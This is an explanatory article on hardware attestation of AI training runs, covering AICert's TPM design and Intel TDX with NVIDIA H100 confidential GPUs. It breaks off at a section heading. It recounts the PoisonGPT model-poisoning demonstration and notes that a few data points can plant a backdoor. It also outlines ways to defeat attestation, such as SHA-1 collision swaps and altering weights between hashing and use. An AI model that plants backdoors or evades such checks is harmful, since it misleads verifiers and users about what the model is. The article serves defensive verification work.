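# Hardware attestation of model training: trusted platform modules and confidential GPUs

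## How weights can be tied to the way they were trained

Hardware attestation of model training produces evidence of how an AI model was trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts step by step using a body of data. During training, a security component in the machine records short fingerprints of the data, the code, the settings and the finished weights, and signs them. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the files. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented an early system of this kind, AICert, a joint project of the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security. AICert relies on a security component that most servers already contain. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a later design for processors and GPUs that shield their memory from the owner of the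 machine.

### What a file of weights leaves open

A builder, the party that trains a model, may publish the model's weights along with a page naming the data and code that produced them, but nothing in the weights file confirms that the page is accurate. Nobody can read billions of weights the way one reads a program, and tests of the model's behavior catch only what they probe. In *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, Huynh and Hardouin describe an earlier demonstration in which their company, Mithril Security, altered a language model's weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. An edit like that can leave the rest of the model's behavior, and most of its test scores, unchanged.

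If an auditor knew for certain which code and data had produced the weights, the auditor could examine those instead. Clean code and clean data don't guarantee a well-behaved model, but they are at least things a person can search. The claim to prove fits on one line: *these weights came from running this code, with these settings, on this data*. *PAL*M* gives a more formal version, which in simplified notation reads

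weights = Train(dataset, configuration, architecture, tokenizer),

where the configuration holds the settings of the run, the architecture is the model's layout and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into units. This looks like a calculation that a skeptic could simply repeat.

### Why retraining is a poor check

Repeating a training run is expensive. Huynh and Hardouin put the cost of reproducing Llama 65B, a Meta language model that is now several generations old, at about $5 million. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released.

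A skeptic who paid to repeat the training would probably get different weights. Computers store most numbers in a format that keeps a fixed number of digits, so each addition rounds its result, and the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and many programs combine the partial sums in an order that varies from run to run.

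Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific papers by subject. The only source of variation they left in was a parallel addition with no fixed order. After ten passes through the data, they had 1,000 different sets of weights, all with a similar final error. Fixing the order of the addition made the outputs identical to the last bit but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

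That was a toy network, but language models use the same arithmetic. *DASH* (2026) compares identical runs of the step that computes how each weight should change. It finds differences of about 0.0001 when the order of addition can vary, and none when it is fixed. Training then feeds each small difference into the next step. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which a one-bit change to the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

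Training also involves deliberate random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A builder can publish the seed, the number that starts the random generator, but a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each draw a different sequence from the same seed (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that two types of GPU may produce different results even without random draws, because they have different numbers of computing units and so divide the same multiplication differently.

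Variation between repeated training runs is not inevitable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it fixed the order of operations throughout training with "minimal performance overhead". But a computation that gives the same result twice on one machine may not give it on another. The deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

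Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, aimed for the stronger property by training Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can replay a single training step on consumer hardware and get exactly the same bits. They report that training ran about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch on the six machines they used. Gensyn also had to publish the whole dataset and a copy of the weights from every hundredth step. That suits an open project, but a builder with private data could not offer the public the same check.

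*ReplayAudit* (2026) warns that if a verifier tolerates even small differences in the weights, an adversary could accumulate small hidden changes. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen input triggers. Another test that takes little compute checks for signs that the model has memorized the declared data. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that a model can memorize all the declared data and still have trained on other data.

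In Liu and Sharma's own method, the trainer's machine writes a signed log of every step, and a checker replays a random few. This slowed a run with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. However, the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a deliberately obscured program running on the trainer's own computer. Purely mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly don't need this assumption, but according to *OVIG* (2026), they still require too much computation for routine training of large models. Hardware attestation also uses a log made during the run, but replaces the obscured program with a physical component.

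### From a signature to an attestation

The log uses hashes to refer to very large files compactly. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method produces 256 bits whether the file is a single sentence or a whole training set, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A list of hashes therefore identifies exact files without containing them. Anyone who holds the dataset can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the log.

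To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute it from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message has not changed since. The builder of a model could hash the data, code, settings and weights, then sign the list of hashes.

A builder's signature on a claim about training proves who made the claim but provides no evidence about the run itself. For example, a builder could train on the declared dataset plus 300 undisclosed documents, then hash only the declared part and sign. The signature would be valid and every hash would match its file, but the claim would be false. The signature still has some value because it stops the builder from disowning the claim later.

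So the signature has to come from a component that received its information during the run and whose private key the builder cannot use. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document from the body that develops internet standards, and it describes the general scheme. A measurement is a hash of software or data that a trusted component takes and keeps for later reporting. Each layer of software is normally measured by the layer that starts it. When a machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system before running it, that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and so on. Because each layer is measured before it runs, a tampered layer cannot falsify its own measurement, provided that the layers beneath it are sound.

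Every check in the chain depends on the root of trust, a component or key that the verifier must assume is trustworthy. This usually means trusting a manufacturer, which issues a certificate for a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the device.

Attestation is a signed statement by such hardware about what it measured. It is called *remote* attestation when the verifier, who checks the statement, is somewhere else. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The security component signs the nonce together with its stored measurements to produce a quote. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce matches the one it sent, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the known good measurements for the software that should be running.

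The nonce stops a machine whose software has been tampered with from replaying a quote made before the tampering. But as Birkholz and colleagues note, the measurements inside a quote can be much older than the signature. A fresh quote in June can cover a training run that ended in March, and the nonce alone does not date the run.

Attesting a training run produces a training record, a signed statement that ties the hash of the weights to the hashes of the run's data, code and settings. Because the record describes the run that took place, the verifier doesn't have to repeat it, and it doesn't matter that a second run would produce different weights.

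### The parties, and what they need protected

The builder trains the model and wants others to believe its claims about the training. The host operator runs the machine. The verifier, who might be a regulator, a customer or an auditor, checks the training record. The hardware vendor makes the security component and vouches for its keys.

A large laboratory with its own data center is both builder and host operator, so the party with the strongest motive to falsify the record also possesses the machines. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that in many uses the owner must be unable to extract the signing keys. A startup that rents GPUs, by contrast, has a cloud company as its host operator, and the two may have no reason to collude.

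The parties also want different kinds of protection. Integrity means that nobody altered the run or its record, so the code, data and weights are the ones on the list. Confidentiality means that others cannot read the data or the weights. A run can have either one without the other. A builder might fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) on a public dataset, using a machine whose operator can read everything in memory. If the operator changes nothing, the record is accurate and the run has integrity but no confidentiality. AICert, which accepted only public data, was designed for this kind of integrity. A hospital might instead train on patient files in encrypted memory that outsiders cannot read, while its training script also reads a folder that the record omits. The patients' data would stay secret, but the record would be wrong.

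Integrity in this sense is not quality. If the declared dataset contains poisoned examples, an accurate record lists the hash of a poisoned dataset.

### Two kinds of security hardware

A trusted platform module, or TPM, is a security component that stores measurements and signs them. TPMs have long been used to show that a computer started with the expected software. A virtual TPM does this in software for a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Another component has to send the TPM each measurement, so a verifier who relies on the TPM's signed measurements, called a quote, also relies on that component. A TPM also doesn't hide the training data or the weights from whoever runs the machine.

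A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100, protects the secrecy of data and weights where most of the training happens. It shields its memory from the host, encrypts its traffic with a confidential virtual machine, and signs a report on its own state. The main processor isolates and encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host operator. Confidential training needs both the GPU and the virtual machine because data and weights pass between processor and GPU throughout a run, and a gap on either side would expose them.

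### The AI bill of materials

Signed measurements are strings of digits, which are of little use to a regulator or a customer on their own. They are supposed to support an AI bill of materials, an idea from ordinary software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines the software version as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application. An organization can use it to check, for instance, whether it runs a component with a known flaw. An AI version adds the datasets, training code, settings and weights.

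In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on the minimum contents of a bill of materials for AI. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Even a complete inventory may rest only on the builder's word. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of existing formats and proposes its own. Model cards, the descriptive pages that usually accompany published models, are self-reported. The AI extensions of SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software inventories, can list a dataset and a set of weights without cryptographically linking them. TAIBOM adds signed hashes throughout, which makes later tampering detectable. But if only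 the builder signs the link between data and weights, the format does not solve the case of the 300 undisclosed documents.

Aguirre and Millet want to use hardware to link weights to their training. In their scheme, the bill of materials includes the hash of the weights, so it applies to only one model, and its entries on data, code and procedure are based on measurements from the training run. A person must still examine the hashed files to check other entries, such as who owns the copyright in the data.

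## AICert: a trusted platform module signs a fine-tuning run

### From PoisonGPT to a proof of concept

Mithril Security's altered model, which made a false claim about the moon landing, was called PoisonGPT, and the company used it in 2023 to announce AICert. *PoisonGPT* explains how Huynh and Hardouin made the model. They started from GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and applied ROME, a published method for changing one fact in a trained model without changing others. On ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where builders share models, under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

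People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Hugging Face's head of communications agreed that the origin of models and data is a key issue, but said Mithril's framing also advertised the company.

The demonstration makes a weaker case for security hardware than it seems to. If EleutherAI had signed the hash of its own weights, any user who checked the signature would have detected the edited copy without a TPM. But a signature only protects against someone impersonating the builder, and AICert addresses the harder case where users don't trust the builder itself.

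Mithril and the Future of Life Institute presented the working proof of concept in July 2024. Probably no one has maintained it since. A public index last checked the code page, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), in May 2025 and lists the latest change as June 25, 2024, four weeks before the two organizations published their article. Mithril had already announced in early 2024 that it would focus its resources on a tool for building web agents. The French startup H Company bought Mithril in the second half of 2024 (Sifted, *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup*, 2025). H's chief executive later confirmed the purchase and said H had wanted Mithril's security work and staff (Sifted, *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents*, 2025). The product page, Mithril Security's *AICert*, still has a sign-up for a beta version.

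The underlying technology is in better health. The current version of the TPM standard, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, dates from March 2026.

### Measured boot and the extend rule

A TPM keeps the hashes it receives in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Measured boot fills these registers as the machine starts, with each stage hashing the next before starting it.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register with a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

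PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m),

where m is the measurement, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The registers used for measured boot return to their starting value, normally zero, only when the machine restarts.

A toy example with two-digit numbers illustrates the rule. The toy hash joins the old value and the measurement into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. The firmware measures the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, as 12. Dividing 0012 by 97 leaves 12, so the register now holds 12. The boot loader then measures the operating system as 45, and dividing 1245 by 97 leaves 81. A verifier who knows the right software expects the register to hold 81.

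If the same two measurements arrive in the opposite order, the register goes to 45 first. Then 4512 leaves 50, so the reordering shows.

Suppose an attacker has installed a tampered operating system whose measurement is 46. The boot loader measures it before starting it, and 1246 leaves 82, so the register is already wrong when the attacker's code begins to run. To get the register back to 81, the attacker can only extend it again. This works with the toy hash, because an invented measurement of 29 gives 8229, which leaves 81. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the boot loader then measures the tampered system again.

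A register stays the same size however many measurements go into it. *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide to checking routers and similar devices with TPMs, mentions registers that take in thousands of measurements. The machine therefore also keeps a log of what it measured. The log needs no protection of its own, because the verifier feeds the logged hashes through the extend rule and checks that the result equals the signed register value. If someone has deleted or altered an entry, the two will differ.

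A verifier can often skip the log for the early stages of startup, because the same software always loads in the same order and produces one known final value. In the sample reference values in AICert's code, for example, registers 12 and 13 must both be zero. These registers would record any startup options and extensions to the operating system. Only a restart can return an extended register to zero, so a zero is good evidence that nobody added either.

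### The endorsement key and the attestation key

A TPM has an endorsement key that identifies it, and the manufacturer normally certifies this key. According to a glossary from OpenSecurityTraining, the endorsement key is used only to certify other keys. These are attestation keys, which sign quotes.

The separation prevents a simple forgery. If one key signed any text on request, malware could write out the register values of a clean machine and have the TPM sign them, producing what looks like a genuine quote. Fedorkow and colleagues require an attestation key that signs only quotes, which the TPM assembles from its own registers and the verifier's nonce. The private half of the key never leaves the TPM.

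The certifying authority must also confirm that the attestation key belongs to a real TPM and not to a program imitating one. Most endorsement keys can decrypt but not sign, so the authority encrypts a secret that the TPM will release only if it holds both the endorsement key and the attestation key. If the TPM returns the correct secret, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

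AICert uses virtual TPMs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the cloud provider vouches for a virtual TPM's signing key, so Microsoft fills the role that the chip manufacturer has with a physical TPM.

### One run in order

AICert's sample job fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on a file of 2,000 example instructions. The builder writes a settings file for Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program. The file must specify the exact versions of the model and dataset, so nobody can change what the names refer to between the run and the check.

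One command then starts a virtual machine on Azure. By default it is an ordinary machine with an NVIDIA A100, a GPU without confidential computing. The machine boots from a prepared disk image that contains Mithril's operating system, Axolotl and a server program that manages the run. The steps from here on follow Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*.

As the machine starts, measured boot fills the lower registers with hashes of the firmware and the operating system. The server then hashes its own certificate, the file that identifies it on encrypted connections, and extends PCR 15 with the result. Before the builder's computer sends anything, it requests a quote and closes the connection if the software measurements are wrong. Including the certificate's hash guards against an impostor who relays a genuine machine's quote but presents a different certificate.

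Next the server downloads the base model and the dataset, hashes them and extends PCR 14 with the result. Axolotl then trains the model inside a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The container has no connection to the outside during training, so Axolotl cannot fetch an undeclared file. A builder who wanted to add 300 undisclosed documents would have to include them in the inputs, and their hash would go into PCR 14 with the rest. The machine's network rules are part of the disk image, so loosening them changes PCR 4.

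When training ends, the server hashes the finished weights and extends PCR 8. It then requests a quote over all the registers and packs the quote and its details into a file, which it returns to the builder with the weights. This file is the training record, which Mithril calls an AI certificate.

The TPM takes no part in the training and would sign any hash the server sent it, including the hash of a file unrelated to the run. The registers do not show that the inputs came before the outputs, because the extend rule preserves order only within a single register, and AICert puts inputs in PCR 14 and outputs in PCR 8. The link between data and weights therefore depends on the server program. The quote shows that a particular, publicly readable program was running, and anyone can read it to see that it hashes the inputs, trains on them and then hashes the result.

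This explains why AICert restricts the builder to Axolotl. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* advertises the freedom to "use your preferred tooling for training", but the documented workflow supports only Axolotl. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar restriction on its own training platform, where users supply data and settings but no code. It argues that a user who could run arbitrary code could alter files or falsify the record. The platform uses no security hardware, so the verifier has to trust the operator's claim that the approved software was running. In AICert, the TPM's quote gives the verifier evidence of this.

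### What the verifier checks

Mithril supplies a program that checks the signature on the quote and compares the software measurements with reference values. The program cannot determine which dataset the builder was supposed to use or what the finished weights should be, so a person has to check the dataset and the weights.

| Register | What it covers | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| PCRs 0 to 3 | Firmware | The program |
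| PCR 4 | The operating system, including its network rules | The program |
| PCRs 12 and 13 | Startup options and system extensions, which must be absent | The program |
| PCR 15 | The server's certificate | A person |
| PCR 14 | The inputs, such as the base model and dataset | A person |
| PCR 8 | The finished weights | A person |

Suppose a builder announces that it trained on dataset A but submits dataset B. The automatic check succeeds because the run on B is genuine and used the expected software. Only someone who obtains dataset A, computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the record will notice the substitution. They also have to hash the weights they downloaded, because the record might belong to a different model.

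The base model needs to be checked with the same care. A builder could fine-tune PoisonGPT with AICert and receive a valid record. The record would contain PoisonGPT's hash where a reader might expect GPT-J-6B's, and the program would not report an error.

Someone who checks the record a year later cannot send a nonce, because the virtual machine may no longer exist. An old quote is good enough for this purpose, because the record describes a finished run and copying it doesn't change which weights and inputs it lists.

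The reference values are a more serious problem. The script that builds AICert's disk image also generates the measurements to expect from it. A verifier who took those values from the builder would be relying on the builder to check the builder's own claims. It is safer to build the image from the public code and derive the values independently, but this works only if the build gives the same result each time. PCR 0 also covers Azure's firmware, so a firmware update can change the correct value, and an abandoned project has nobody to publish the new one.

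The training record includes the amount of computation used, the only number in it that is not a hash. This could matter to a regulator, because some rules apply only above a certain amount. The figure comes from the Transformers trainer, part of a widely used library that Axolotl relies on. Mithril Security argues that it is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the length of the run, which counts idle time as work. That is reasonable, but the figure is still the training software's own estimate rather than a hardware measurement, so its credibility depends on the measurements that identify the software. It also leaves out the computation used to train the base model, which is usually most of the total for a fine-tuned model.

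### The trouble with SHA-1

The sample register values are 256 bits long, which fits SHA-256, but AICert's instructions for the manual check also mention another hash function, SHA-1. Users should compare the values in the record with "known SHA256 (for GitHub commits) or SHA1 hashes (for other input files)". The sentence may have the two reversed, since Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, normally identifies versions by SHA-1. In any case, the sample job identifies both its base model and its dataset by codes labeled "sha1".

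SHA-1 is no longer safe against collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. Researchers published the first such pair in 2017. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if an attacker can replace a measured file with another with the same hash, attestation will not detect the switch. They recommend TPM 2.0 partly because it supports SHA-256.

The builder could exploit this by preparing a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same SHA-1 hash, training on the poisoned one and publishing the clean one. A verifier who relied on that hash would not detect the swap. The builder would have to construct both files, because nobody has a practical way to match the hash of a file that someone else made. The risk is therefore mainly in datasets that the builder compiled, rather than well-known public ones. Git also rejects files that show signs of the known attacks, which makes the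 swap harder but is not reliable protection. Recording a SHA-256 hash of every input file would solve the problem with almost no extra work.

### The gap between measurement and use

A hash describes a file only at the moment someone computes it. Suppose the server hashes the dataset at 10:00 and Axolotl reads it at 10:05. If an intruder changes the copy on disk or in memory at 10:03, the model trains on the altered data, but PCR 14 still contains the hash of the original.

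The end of the run has the same weakness. If an intruder alters the weights in memory just before the server hashes them, the hash of the altered weights goes into PCR 8 with the hashes of the clean inputs. An edit like the one in PoisonGPT would then have a valid training record, because the mismatch only appears if the weights are changed after they are hashed.

A TPM cannot prevent this, because it does not shield the machine's memory. The quote also does not reveal a later break-in. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the operating system during training, the boot registers already hold their correct values, and the attacker does not have to extend them again. Fedorkow and colleagues explicitly leave continuous checking of running software out of their guide and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on. Vandendriessche and colleagues make the same distinction, crediting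 AICert with "strong platform integrity but only coarse runtime visibility".

The host operator can exploit this gap more easily than a builder who rents the machine from Azure. The builder has no access to the layer beneath the machine and cannot submit a program through AICert, so they would have to find a flaw that a malicious settings file, model or dataset could trigger. The host operator needs no such flaw, because it controls the software underneath the virtual machine and can read or change an ordinary machine's memory.

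### What the design offers, and whom it trusts

AICert's main advantage is that it requires little special hardware and little extra computation. Most servers already have a TPM, as Aguirre and Millet point out, and the GPU needs no security features. Mithril reports no slowdown during training. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because the TPM is idle while the GPU works. Most of the extra work is hashing files before and after training. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish in under two and a half minutes.

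With AICert, the verifier no longer has to take the builder's word about which files went into the run, but does have to trust the cloud provider completely. The provider administers the machines and supplies the virtual TPM, and Mithril Security acknowledges that its trust model assumes the provider is honest. Running the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine can weaken that assumption, but AICert doesn't do this by default. The verifier also has to trust Mithril's operating system, server and checking program, or find someone competent to inspect the code.

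That trade-off is sensible for a startup that rents GPUs from Microsoft. It achieves very little for a large laboratory with its own data center, because the laboratory itself would be the trusted provider. The laboratory could change memory during the run or, if it controlled a virtual TPM, have false measurements signed.

The proof of concept also had practical limits, most of which Aguirre and Millet list. It worked only on Azure and only with data that was publicly available online. Huynh and Hardouin had earlier suggested that a trusted third party, such as a regulator, could inspect confidential data and sign a report on the weights, but AICert did not include such a procedure. No outside party had audited the system, and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. In its documentation, Mithril warns against using AICert in production.

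AICert also covered only fine-tuning. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet hoped to extend it to the full training process, but the default virtual machine has a single GPU, and Mithril still listed support for several GPUs among its future plans. Training a large model from scratch involves thousands of GPUs spread over many machines, each with its own TPM and quote. A verifier would need evidence that the machines exchanged data only with one another and that no unmeasured machine had joined them, and AICert has no mechanism for providing it.

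Some of Mithril's claims overstate what AICert can prove. The company offers "irrefutable proof of model provenance" and suggests that builders could use AICert to prove they used no copyrighted or biased data. But its technical overview states that AICert can certify only that specific code ran on some data, and that users must examine both for themselves. Even if the hashes are correct, that examination may not be able to rule out a backdoor.

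As their first improvement, Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs, which would have protected the data and weights in memory during the run.

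## Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100: what the processor and the GPU each sign

A confidential GPU would have closed part of AICert's gap between measurement and use, because the host operator cannot read or alter the GPU's protected memory during training. The GPU also signs a report on its own state, but this report contains nothing about the training run, so a verifier also needs a statement signed by the processor that controls the GPU. *PAL*M* uses an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, and an NVIDIA H100.

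### Why the GPU cannot work alone

In a training job, the main processor reads the dataset from disk, starts the training program, sends data and instructions to the GPU and saves the finished weights. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, point out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU receives any of it, and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker inside that virtual machine could swap the dataset, and the GPU would train on the substitute with no sign of trouble. NVIDIA's confidential mode therefore works only with a confidential virtual machine, which Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV, can provide. In the documentation for its attestation service, Intel (2026) likewise describes attesting the GPU alone as an incomplete solution.

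A confidential virtual machine can encrypt a file before writing it to a disk, but a GPU has to calculate with unencrypted data, so the GPU must itself be protected. Red Hat (2026), a software company, lists four conditions for using one: the GPU supports confidential computing, it starts in that mode, its link to the virtual machine is secure, and it passes attestation before use. The host's software must also assign the GPU directly to the virtual machine.

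NVIDIA publishes only high-level descriptions of how confidential computing works on the H100. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the missing detail by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU and comparing it with the company's patents, but they used an AMD processor rather than an Intel one with TDX. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, covers TDX and the H100 together on Google's cloud in its report *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025).

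### What the processor measures

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. The host operator's software still creates it and decides when it runs, so the operator could start one with the wrong contents. To make this detectable, Intel's TDX module, a protected layer of software between the host and the virtual machine, keeps several measurements.

The launch measurement, MRTD, is a 48-byte hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, which are usually just its virtual firmware (the first code it runs) rather than the whole disk. MRTD does not change after launch.

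Four runtime registers, RTMR 0 to 3, record what happens next. Like a TPM's PCRs, they can only be extended by software. The firmware and operating system add their measurements as the machine starts. CENSUS built an Ubuntu system image and calculated in advance exactly what RTMR 1 would contain, which suggests that a verifier could derive at least some reference values independently. In Intel's sample attestation result, RTMR 0 to 2 hold measurements and RTMR 3 is still zero. Software inside the virtual machine can use a free register like this for later measurements, such as the hash of a dataset.

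The last important field, REPORTDATA, holds 64 bytes that the software in the virtual machine chooses each time it requests a report. That is enough for a 32-byte nonce and a SHA-256 hash, or for one longer hash that covers many items. The processor copies these bytes into the report without checking what they mean.

A runtime register is better suited to a history of the run, and REPORTDATA to a nonce or a final summary. If software puts the hash of dataset A in REPORTDATA and requests a signed statement, then does the same for dataset B, both statements are valid and neither reveals the other. If the software instead extends RTMR 3 with the hash of A and then of B, the register's value depends on both, and the software cannot erase the first without restarting the virtual machine.

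### How a local report becomes a quote

When software in the virtual machine requests a report, the processor combines MRTD, the runtime registers and REPORTDATA. It protects the result with a code that only the same processor can check, so a verifier on another machine cannot use the report.

The virtual machine then passes the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel program that runs outside the virtual machine in its own protected memory. The enclave confirms that the report came from the same processor and signs it to produce a quote. It derives its signing key from a secret that Intel fused into the processor during manufacturing. A second Intel enclave certifies this key with another key specific to the processor, and Intel certifies that second key. The host can refuse to deliver a report or a quote, but it can't change either one without being detected.

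To check the quote, the verifier follows the certificates up to Intel's root certificate, verifies the signature, compares MRTD and the runtime registers with reference values, and confirms that REPORTDATA contains the expected nonce or hash. The quote also includes a measurement of the TDX module and a debug setting. The verifier must reject the quote if debugging is on, because the host can then read the virtual machine's private memory.

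A genuine quote can come from a processor with known weaknesses. Intel's sample result, for example, marks the processor "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories as the reason. The signature on such a quote is still valid, so the verifier needs a policy on whether to accept it.

### The GPU's keys and certificates

NVIDIA fuses a unique device identity key into each H100 during manufacturing. Like a TPM's endorsement key, it is used to establish trust in a second key, which signs the reports. The GPU creates this attestation key when it starts by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so a change to the measured firmware produces a different key. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

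According to Gu and colleagues, five certificates connect a report to NVIDIA:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key that checks the report.
2. The device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the GPU's identity.
4. The model certificate links that authority to NVIDIA's root.
5. The root certificate is the one the verifier must trust from the start.

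The GPU supplies the first two certificates and NVIDIA's driver supplies the others, including the root. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the checking program replaces the driver's root with its own copy. The program also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked.

### The GPU's report

The checking program, which can run inside the virtual machine, sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, which hold hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

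The program uses these version numbers to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA, which publishes a signed file for each version of the driver and the VBIOS. The program checks the signatures on the files, then compares the measurements with the reference values. If they all match, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state so that it accepts work.

AICert left the verifier to find a source of trustworthy reference values. NVIDIA supplies them for the GPU. But the values for the virtual machine depend on its firmware, operating system and training software, so whoever designs the training system still has to publish them or make them reproducible.

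### The encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU

The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data over a connection that the host operator can tap. To protect the data, NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU under an industry standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and for each direction of data transfer.

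The H100 cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so software in the virtual machine encrypts each batch of training data and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the batch, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return by the same route. A counter on each channel advances with every message, so the host causes an error if it resends an old batch.

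NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU is partly closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not observe every step of this route for training data and inferred some steps from the keys the software requested. On other routes, they found that the contents of commands were encrypted but some surrounding information was not. A hostile host could use that information to reorder, repeat or drop certain management commands, which they describe as a partial loss of integrity. They reported the problems to NVIDIA.

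The GPU also blocks the host from accessing protected GPU memory and most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole register space from the host in confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned other values, and no public document explains what all of those registers do.

If the driver also fetches the GPU's attestation report through the session, the report must come from the GPU that will receive the data. A host that substituted another GPU partway through would not have the session's keys, so the encrypted traffic would fail.

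### Where the training hashes enter

In Intel's sample result, the entries for each GPU include its hardware model, its individual identifier, its driver and VBIOS versions, whether debugging is off, and whether its measurements matched. No entry identifies the training program, the dataset or the weights. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings would produce identical measurements even if one trained on the declared dataset and the other on that dataset plus 300 undisclosed documents.

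The hashes of the training run must therefore be recorded in the processor's quote. Software in the virtual machine hashes the data, code, settings and finished weights, then either extends a runtime register with the hashes or includes them in REPORTDATA.

| What the verifier wants to know | Processor's quote | GPU's report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware genuine? | Yes, for the Intel processor | Yes, for the individual GPU |
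| Which firmware was running? | The virtual machine's firmware and the TDX module | The GPU's firmware |
| Was debugging off? | Yes, for the virtual machine | Yes, for the GPU |
| Was the GPU driver intact? | Only if the measurements cover it | No, although the report identifies its version |
| Which program, data and weights were involved? | Only if software in the virtual machine adds their hashes | No |

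CENSUS explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads into it, but not the driver itself, which runs in the virtual machine. A malicious driver could load the correct firmware and still interfere with the encrypted session, so the processor's measurements have to cover the driver, for example through a hash of the disk image that contains it.

The training program also needs to be measured. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a measuring component to the operating system of a confidential virtual machine. The startup measurements cover this component, which then hashes the AI program and signs the hash. A separate service checks the hash against the user's policy and releases the keys to the data only if it matches.

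The signature shows only that a virtual machine with particular measurements supplied the training hash. As with AICert's TPM, the verifier still relies on the measured software to hash the same files it trains on.

### How to bind the two statements

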